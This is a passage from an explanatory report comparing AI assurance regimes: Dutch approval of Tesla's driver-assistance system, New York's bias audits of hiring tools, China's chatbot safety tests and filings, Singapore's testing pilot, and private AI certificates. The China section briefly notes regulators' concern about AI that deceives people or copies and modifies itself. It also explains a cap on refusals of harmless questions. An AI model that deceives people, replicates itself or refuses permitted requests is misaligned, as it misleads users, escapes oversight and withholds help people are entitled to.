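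In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had also given RDW safety statistics from Tesla's own publications. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticized the statistics, and the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026)). RDW's own tests are a reasonable answer to the criticism, but outsiders cannot fully check them because RDW treats much of the file as commercially sensitive.

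Emails that Reuters later obtained show that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). The emails do not prove that RDW gave way. But a carmaker can choose among the EU's approval authorities and pays the one it picks, so an authority that tests thoroughly risks losing business to a less thorough one.

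RDW has asked Tesla for monthly reports instead of the usual yearly ones. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", a term RDW does not define. Even an absence of deaths over that distance is not yet informative, because at RAND's fatality rate human drivers would have an 85% chance of covering it without one. On 1 December, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that RDW still knew of no incident that had required it to intervene.

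Other governments' objections led to the first important change. RDW had approved a version of FSD Supervised that let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit, such as 150 km/h on a 100 km/h road. Germany would support EU-wide approval only if Tesla reduced the maximum to 10% above the limit and renamed the system (Herger (2026), in *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon*). Tesla then requested these changes, and RDW approved them on 3 November (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

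According to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, the margin returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and Tesla sends out the change as an ordinary software update. RDW assessed the change, found no harmful effect on how the car drives, and concluded that the existing approval documents could stay unchanged. It informed the nine other member states that had recognised its approval by then. San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, also lists a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

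Before recognising an approval, other countries can look for problems that the first authority missed. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), spent part of the year assessing the system for Finnish conditions and recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026). EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population. The vote could take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). If the Commission refuses authorisation after the vote, Article 39 requires RDW to revoke its provisional approval six months later.

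## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results, even if they are unfavorable. The city does not approve the software itself the way RDW approves cars. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law in any jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial hiring software.

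### What employers have to do

The law applies to software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends job applicants or candidates for promotion, mainly for jobs tied to an office in the city. Under a 2023 rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law covers this software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

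The CV-screening tool falls under the law if recruiters simply interview the highest-scoring applicants. If an employer instead gives the score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's own reading of the CV 40%, and a work sample 20%, the employer can use the same software without an audit, because the score counts for no more than the recruiter's reading.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the figures for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. This notice can go on the careers page and must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the law does not require the employer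 to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law places no duties on the vendor, whereas the EU's AI Act puts the main duties on the provider. A vendor can commission one audit and share it with its customers, who remain responsible for having one.

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this "audit" is mostly a third-party test, and it does not lead to a certificate. The auditor does not have to be accredited, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, confirms that the city does not approve auditors. An auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, though one of them normally pays for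 the audit.

### How the impact ratio works

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 27 of 90 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

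Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a result of 0.75, or 0.40, and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Illinois has gone further than Local Law 144 in regulating AI in hiring. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

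Readers of an audit will probably compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline used in US federal employment practice. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may disadvantage a group and needs a closer look. The guideline is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

The 0.75 ratio in the example is below the line, but it is weak evidence that the tool treats men and women differently. If the tool treated them alike, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about 15% of samples of this size. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, a gap this wide would almost never occur by chance. DCWP does not require statistical significance, so a reader has to look at the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

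Small groups make this worse. In one of the city's worked examples, 168 people apply and the tool scores them for "culture fit". The ratio is 1.00 for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and 0.67 for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. Each of these groups has four people, and one person's score accounts for the whole difference. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but each of these makes up 2.4%.

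For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can hide a large disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each group score above the median, so the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the interview rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, a ratio of 0.43. The rule allows auditors to report this second ratio but does not require it.

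### Whose data, and which version

The audit should use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Several employers may pool their records, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job.

Pooling employers' data gives larger samples, which reduces the effect of chance, but a large employer's results can mask a small one's. Suppose the employer with the 0.75 ratio pools its data with a warehouse company where the tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The combined ratio is 0.98. Both employers may publish that figure, which doesn't show how the tool treats women who apply to the first employer.

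If there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, and DCWP requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. Neither the law nor the rule expressly requires a new audit when the vendor updates the tool. A vendor could replace the underlying language model the week after an audit, and its customers could arguably rely on the old figures for the rest of the year. Even a new audit may describe an earlier version of the tool, because historical data come from whichever version was running at the time.

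### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the sample came from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

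In total, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. More notices may exist, because employers can send them by email and the students did not submit applications.

These figures do not establish a 5% compliance rate, because some of the 253 employers with city jobs and no visible audit probably use no such software. Others may use it but give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or may have an audit that they chose not to publish. Researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot tell the exempt from the non-compliant, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check.

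The discretion comes from the definition, which depends on how much weight a score carries in an employer's internal process, and the employer itself describes that process. There is no central register of audits. The law would be easier to enforce if every large employer in the city had to file a short statement of which tools it uses and how.

The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues doubt that the tools on the market are that fair, and suspect that employers with bad results keep them private. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many of the tools they knew, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

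At $1,500 a day, the fine for using a tool unlawfully comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. A company with an impact ratio of 0.6 may therefore prefer risking a fine to publishing evidence that a claimant's lawyer could use. Because the published audits may be a biased sample, they are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

### How the city enforced the law

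The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had relied mainly on complaints but received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two in two years. The Comptroller's staff made twelve test calls to 311, the city's information line, and only three were routed correctly. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP also asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer illegally failed to notify them.

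The more damaging finding concerns audits that were already public. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations among them, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote the paper, work for DCI, a consultancy that sells such audits. The 32 companies had at least published something, so they were probably among the more conscientious.

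DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the agency waited for complaints and null compliance would leave it with little evidence either way. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including those to get technical help with reviewing audits and to check whether employers renew them each year. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

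That may have changed with the city's government. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its targets. The law firm advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a speech in which Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws. These are statements of intent, and a published penalty under Local Law 144 would be much better evidence of a change. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

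### The auditors' complaints, and a defence

Some auditors also criticize the method. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list problems with data, the groups that the audit covers and the impact ratio. Both work for Eticas, an audit firm that built software to do the required calculations.

The first data problem is that many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity. DCWP forbids auditors to infer it, for instance from a name. The rule is reasonable because the guesses would often be wrong, but it means auditors must leave these applicants out of the ratio and can only report how many there were. In another of the city's worked examples, the auditor leaves out 250 applicants and counts 2,571.

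Auditors also have to rely heavily on their own judgment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer's auditor usually cannot examine the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings, and instead calculates ratios from a table of outcomes it is given.

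Still, the law produced public audits where there had been almost none. Wright and colleagues counted 13 different reports within five months. A month after enforcement began, they had also found five from software vendors, who had no duty to publish anything. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The Comptroller's staff could find fault with the audits only because employers had to post them. By contrast, a provider that assesses its own hiring tool under the EU's Annex VI does not have to publish its test results.

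### What the ratio misses

Better enforcement would bring more audits, but they would still measure only one kind of unfairness. A tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the app inflates everyone's scores equally, it will still have a good impact ratio.

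A tool can also be less accurate for one group than for another without affecting the ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are qualified, and the tool selects 40 of each, all of them qualified. The ratio is 1.00, but the tool has selected 80% of the qualified men and only 67% of the qualified women. To notice this, the auditor would need to know who was qualified, which is expensive to establish and open to dispute.

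The required calculations do not cover age. In 2023, a tutoring company settled a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such a tool could still have good ratios for sex and race. The calculations also omit disability, which would be harder to add because few applicants disclose one and a tool may affect some disabilities but not others. A tool that penalises a stammer may have no effect on someone who uses a wheelchair, so an average over all disabled applicants would be a poor measure of its effect on either. The instructions on requesting an accommodation are probably more useful to disabled applicants than the audit.

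The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so an employer can use software to search a CV database or choose whom to invite to apply without any audit of that step. Suppose such software invites 900 men and 100 women, all apply, and the CV-screening tool then selects 40% of each group. The published ratio would be 1.00, although the employer would interview 360 men and 40 women.

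## China's tests and filings for generative AI

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess it and then file the service with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). China sets a pass mark for generative AI, whereas New York City lets an employer keep using a hiring tool whatever impact ratio it publishes. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, ranging from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets.

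### From assessment to register

The rules come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other authorities issued in July 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* says they apply to services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes". That phrase is vague, but a chatbot open to everyone plausibly has both. The CV-screening tool would probably fall outside the rules because it gives scores to recruiters and generates nothing for the public.

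The company must complete a filing before it launches the service. It first carries out a security assessment, a duty that SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, links to Article 17 of the Measures. It then submits its report through the local office of the internet regulator, the CAC. Once the CAC has completed the filing, it adds the service to a public list.

The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part, though the legal representative can also fill one of the other roles. An in-house assessment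 is a first-party assessment, as under Annex VI of the EU's AI Act, but in China the regulator receives the report before the product goes on sale.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) records that 1,245 services had completed a national filing by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in September and October. The total at the end of 2025 was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

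An older procedure, algorithm filing, is easy to confuse with generative AI filing. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview, traces it to rules of March 2022 on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next short video or rank search results. Providers with influence on public opinion must file the algorithm, carry out a security assessment and let users switch off personalisation. In January 2023, a second set of rules extended algorithm filing to "deep synthesis", which includes software that generates text, voices and images. A public chatbot can therefore need both filings, and an entry in one list doesn't prove that the company has completed the other filing.

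### The pass marks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, contains the current test. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps nearly all the numbers from TC260-003.

Testing starts with the training data. The company samples each source before and after collecting from it, and may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". For each type of data, such as text or images, people then check at least 4,000 random items, and 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and 98% of that sample must be acceptable. A company with a billion documents would have to run 100 million of them through the software, and could still pass this check if two million of those contained prohibited content.

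The company builds three banks of questions to test the model. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions the model must refuse, and the third has at least 500 it must not refuse. The company must update the banks at least monthly. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, and the second has had extra safety training.

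| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 931 (93.1%) | 978 (97.8%) |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 924 (92.4%) | 971 (97.1%) |
| Refusals of questions it must refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 288 (96%) | 299 (99.7%) |
| Refusals of questions it must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% | 12 (4%) | 27 (9%) |

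The first version passes. The second gives far fewer unacceptable answers but fails because it refuses 27 harmless questions, and the limit is 15. Without that limit, a chatbot could score close to 100% by refusing every question, since a refusal contains almost none of the listed risks.

A model can reach the 90% mark while failing most questions on some risks, because the mark is an average over all the risks. The main question bank needs only 20 questions on each of the twelve commercial and personal-rights risks, or 240 out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 from such a bank would contain about 120 of them. A model could give unacceptable answers to 96 of those, answer all the other questions acceptably, and pass with 90.4%. A separate pass mark for each group of risks would prevent this, but it would require larger samples.

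The company also writes the questions and the rules for marking the answers, so two companies could both report 93% after tests of very different difficulty. The 2025 standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, who could repeat the test with their own questions. Their results would be much stronger evidence than the company's figure.

Legally, the standard is only a recommendation, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. A company would still take a considerable risk by ignoring it, because its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation. The 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources are in the main text. The sample and question bank sizes and the refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference", so a company might be able to justify a different method for those. TC260-003 had set the refusal rates as requirements.

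### Politics, discrimination and privacy in one score

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine concern discrimination by traits such as ethnicity, gender, age or health. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property. Seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. The last two, seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, matter for sensitive services such as medical information.

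A Western regulator could adopt much of this list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both documents. Its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that risks such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal data are widely recognised internationally, but describes the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history as specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

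A chatbot has to answer some political questions to pass. The questions it must not refuse must include at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must not harm the national image, so an accurate answer about a famine or a protest could fail, depending on who marks it.

This is the critics' strongest point, and it also makes the result less useful to people who care only about the other risks. A developer cannot take the discrimination test without the political one, and the same score covers discrimination, separatism and trade secrets. A bank that wants a chatbot free of age discrimination therefore learns very little from a filing number.

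China's tests give little coverage to some of the most serious possible harms. In 2024, TC260 told providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for models that could help someone write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. An assessor could still count instructions for a weapon as content prohibited by law, but a company can meet the minimum for every risk without asking a single question about weapons. Audits of frontier models in the United States focus much more on such dangers.

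### After launch

The provider must monitor what users type, both to stop attacks on the model and to detect illegal content. If a user repeatedly enters such content, the provider must take measures such as suspending that user's service. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the provider choose a number and announce it. The provider also needs a complaints channel and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. If monitoring reveals a safety problem, the provider must deal with it promptly and adjust the model.

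The provider must repeat the safety assessment in-house after an "important" update, a term the standard doesn't define. Compliance evaluators look for a record of an assessment after each such update, but under neither document must the provider send the new results to the regulator or wait for a reply. If the first version of the chatbot passes and the company replaces its model three months later, the company decides whether the change is important and, if so, grades the new test itself. Monthly updates to the test questions keep them current, but a pass applies only to the version the company tested.

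Filings can also change. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to the filing information of one service, out of more than 1,100 already on the list. Chinese developers release new models far more often than that, so most updates probably don't change the filing.

A new kind of device can require more paperwork than a new model. In July 2026, Apple completed a filing for its Apple Intelligence features on iPhones. 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) reports that Apple had extended the filing to tablets and laptops by November. For models that run on the device, the standard requires a built-in module that screens the output, keeps safety logs and updates its keywords whenever the device is online. Otherwise, a phone that its owner rarely updates could keep using an outdated model and list of prohibited words.

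### Building on another company's model

A company whose application directly calls someone else's filed model, for example through a programming interface, only has to register the application with the local internet regulator and needs no national filing. By the end of October 2026, 955 applications had been registered this way. They must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

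This saves a small company from testing a model it did not train, and it lets users see which model they are using. But the model's owner tested it on general questions. A travel agency and a psychological counselling service could register applications on the same model, although a bad answer from the counselling service could do far more harm. The 2025 standard requires protective measures suited to the risk in counselling, medicine and finance, and a test of the underlying model cannot replace those measures. The short route also covers only direct use, so a company that retrains the model on its own data may well need its own filing.

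In 2024, TC260 required services built on a third-party foundation model to use a filed one. The 2025 standard dropped this requirement, but that does not necessarily open the market to unfiled foreign models, because the CAC still describes the local route as being for applications that use filed models.

### Enforcement and newer duties

The authorities do act against AI products after launch. The July issue of the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. There were more than six times as many of these products as there are services and applications in the two registers together, so most of them had probably reached the public without filing or registering. The regulator therefore also acts against products that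 are not on its lists.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory and covers both visible labels and hidden data inside the file, according to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions. Users can see whether a visible label is missing, so this duty is much easier to check than a 90% pass rate. In February 2026, the internet regulator cracked down on false information spread without AI labels, Merits & Tree's February issue reports.

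New rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion chatbots, came into force in July 2026. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers must define security requirements for each stage of the service, from deployment through upgrades to shutdown, and may not pass users' conversations to third parties. The 31 risks apply to single answers, but a companion chatbot might harm someone over months of conversation in which every answer looks acceptable. Rules that cover the whole life of the service are at least aimed at this problem. One service that imitates a human personality was among the filings of September and October.

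### The official case and the doubts

The standard's drafters argue that generative AI has brought many new risks and that China urgently needs a safety baseline. The CAC presents filing as a way to promote both innovation and orderly use. The claim about innovation has some merit, because a company that knows the pass marks in advance can prepare for them, while a provider in the EU still has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means.

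Local governments also treat filings as an economic achievement. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reported that the city had 30% of the national total in January. Beijing gives applicants individual guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This helps applicants, but a city competing to have the most filings has a reason not to be too strict.

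In its introduction to the translation of the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in its AI industry. The rules on personal data support that doubt. The evaluator draws at least 4,000 items from the training data, and every item with personal information needs the person's consent or another legal ground. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information without either, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 2% chance of including no such items. Taken literally, the test would fail almost any model trained on large amounts of web text, unless the law's other grounds cover nearly all the personal information in it. Yet 1,245 services have completed their filings, which suggests that assessors interpret those grounds generously or do not apply the test as written.

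Companies that have to take the test also helped to write it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among about forty organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, together with universities and state institutes. The standard lists all of them and the main individual drafters. CEN and CENELEC publish less about the experts on their AI committee.

Outsiders have little evidence on whether regulators apply the test consistently, such as whether a chatbot that passed in Beijing would also have passed in Shanghai. The CAC's announcement gives the number of services that completed a filing, but no scores and no number of unsuccessful applications.

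## Voluntary testing and private certificates

China requires companies to test chatbots before offering them to the public. Singapore and the United Kingdom have relied mainly on voluntary testing, and both have tried to build a market of specialist testing firms. Private organisations also sell AI product certificates that no law requires, mostly to vendors whose customers want evidence before they buy.

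### Singapore's toolkit and pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022. A company runs the software on its own model to measure properties such as fairness and robustness, answers questions about its processes, and gets a report with no pass mark. IMDA designed the first version for models that classify or predict, such as one that scores loan applications. Its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, has a second tool, Moonshot, for language models.

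In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the pilot's rules. The application had to be in use or about to go into use. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and had to run technical tests on the application itself. An audit of the company's procedures, as for ISO/IEC 42001, or a test of the underlying model alone would not have counted.

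The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons for testing whole applications. The amount of error that is tolerable depends on the setting, and an application connects the model to databases and other software that can also fail. One application it lists is an airport's virtual assistant. Even with an excellent language model, such an assistant could send a traveller to the wrong gate if the airport's database were out of date. To catch this, a tester would have to ask about real flights and compare the answers with the airport's current information.

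Another application in the pilot summarised medical reports. A summary can be dangerous even if every statement in it is true, for instance if it omits a penicillin allergy. A doctor would therefore have to list the facts that each summary must include, so that the tester can count omissions as well as invented facts. Suppose the tester checks 200 summaries, each with ten essential facts, and finds 20 omissions. This means 1% of the facts are missing, but if each omission is in a different summary, 10% of the summaries are incomplete.

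According to the Singapore Economic Development Board, IMDA and the foundation concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. They also learned from the pilot that suitable test data rarely exist in advance, that testers should examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, and that using one language model to grade another requires care. If a grading model misses half the omissions in the medical summaries, the measured error rate will be 0.5% when the true rate is 1%.

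The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test such applications, but it cannot show that testing reduces harm, because the participants volunteered and nobody followed a comparable group of untested applications.

The next steps in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* include a "Starter Kit" of voluntary guidelines on four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to attack. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and was still matching companies with testers in May 2026, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Some testers want to replace pass and fail with grades. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a method that rates each aspect of quality on a five-level scale. The method has been tried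 on work connected with the pilot. With such ratings, a buyer could see that a chatbot is strong on accuracy but weak on data protection, which a single pass would not show.

### Britain's plan for a market in assurance

The British government has treated outside testing partly as an industry to promote. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 520 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and put the market's 2024 value at about £1.01 billion. Independent assessors are a fairly small part of that total, which also includes companies that help clients check their own systems. The department thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI came down. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

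The department saw four obstacles: uneven quality among assurance firms, a shortage of skills, poor access to the information assessors need, and too little innovation in testing methods. Poor access already limits New York's bias auditors, who usually cannot examine a vendor's training data or model.

The department preferred to begin by certifying the people who do the testing, because the standards for certifying products or testing methods were still immature. This order is sensible, since a product certificate is worth little if the assessor is incompetent. But a certified professional can still test a tool against a weak requirement, and a buyer can't learn the tool's error rate from the professional's credentials. The department also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, about 1% of the market's value in 2024.

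The government website now labels the roadmap as a publication of "the 2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The label identifies which government published the paper, without cancelling the policy or committing the present government to the fund or a professional certificate. An assurance firm should not count on either without a newer announcement.

### Two private certificates

Vendors that do not want to wait for governments can buy a product certificate now. One such certificate, TRUSTED AI, comes from TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company. Another, AIUC-1, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's record.

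| | TRUSTED AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | A machine-learning application for a defined use | An AI agent |
| Who issues it | TÜV Austria | AIUC |
| Validity | Three years | 12 months |
| Checks in between | A monitoring audit every year | Technical tests at least every three months |
| Who pays | The company that wants the certificate | The company that wants the certificate |
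| Known holders | TÜV Austria names none in its description of the scheme | ElevenLabs, BlackLine, Alpharun and Intercom (for its agent Fin) |
| How a company can lose it | By changing the model without a new assessment | By failing a quarterly test, though AIUC publishes no procedure for this |

The terms given here for TRUSTED AI come from *Solution*, by its certifier, TÜV AUSTRIA. The terms for AIUC-1 come from Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Fin holds the certificate, so it has a reason to praise it, and Mindgard sells software for testing agents. Mindgard says that AIUC has no list price and that the cost depends on the auditor, the size of the deployment and how much the vendor has to fix.

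### TRUSTED AI and the statistics of a pass

TÜV Austria began developing its requirements with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019. In 2023 the two founded a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, with a software research centre in Hagenberg to continue the work. The requirements cover software security, performance, ethics and data protection. TÜV Austria currently certifies only models that use supervised learning, meaning they learn from examples labelled with the right answer. A CV-screening model trained on recruiters' past decisions could qualify, but a customer-service agent built on a language model probably could not.

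Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, explain the performance test. The maker first defines where the product will operate and how to draw random cases from that setting. It then sets a minimum performance level, based on a risk assessment, and must show statistically that the product exceeds that level.

Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the model gets 94 out of 100 test cases right. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least this well about 12% of the time, so the maker has not shown at the usual 5% significance level that its model exceeds the minimum. If the model gets 188 out of 200 right, the accuracy is again 94%, but the chance of such a result falls to about 3%, so the model passes.

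The mix of cases matters too, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. Schweighofer and colleagues list common mistakes, which suggest that the auditors look closely at the data. Some companies tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant to sell across Europe. Others used image filters to imitate difficult conditions that their cameras had never recorded. A frequent fault is data leakage, where information from the test cases gets into the training. In a case outside the scheme, researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and split the images at random between training and validation data. Images of the same patient ended up in both, so the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. An auditor who read only the final accuracy figure would have missed this flaw. Performance fell when the researchers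 kept all of each patient's images in the same set.

The scheme requires strong proof but, like ISO/IEC 42001, largely lets the maker choose the threshold. Buyers therefore need to see the threshold, because two certified tools may have met very different ones.

After an update, the maker has to show again that its model is adequate. As under an FDA change plan, repeated testing creates a risk that a version will eventually pass by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two remedies. In the stricter one, the maker tests successive versions in order at the 5% level, and no later version can pass after one has failed. In the other, the maker divides the 5% among its planned versions. With five versions, the first is tested at the 1% level. The second is tested at 2% if the first passes and at 1% if it fails. The result of 188 out of 200 would fail at 1%, so the maker would need more test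 cases. Both methods keep the overall chance of approving an inadequate model at 5% or less, but Schweighofer and colleagues describe their use for retrained models as ongoing research.

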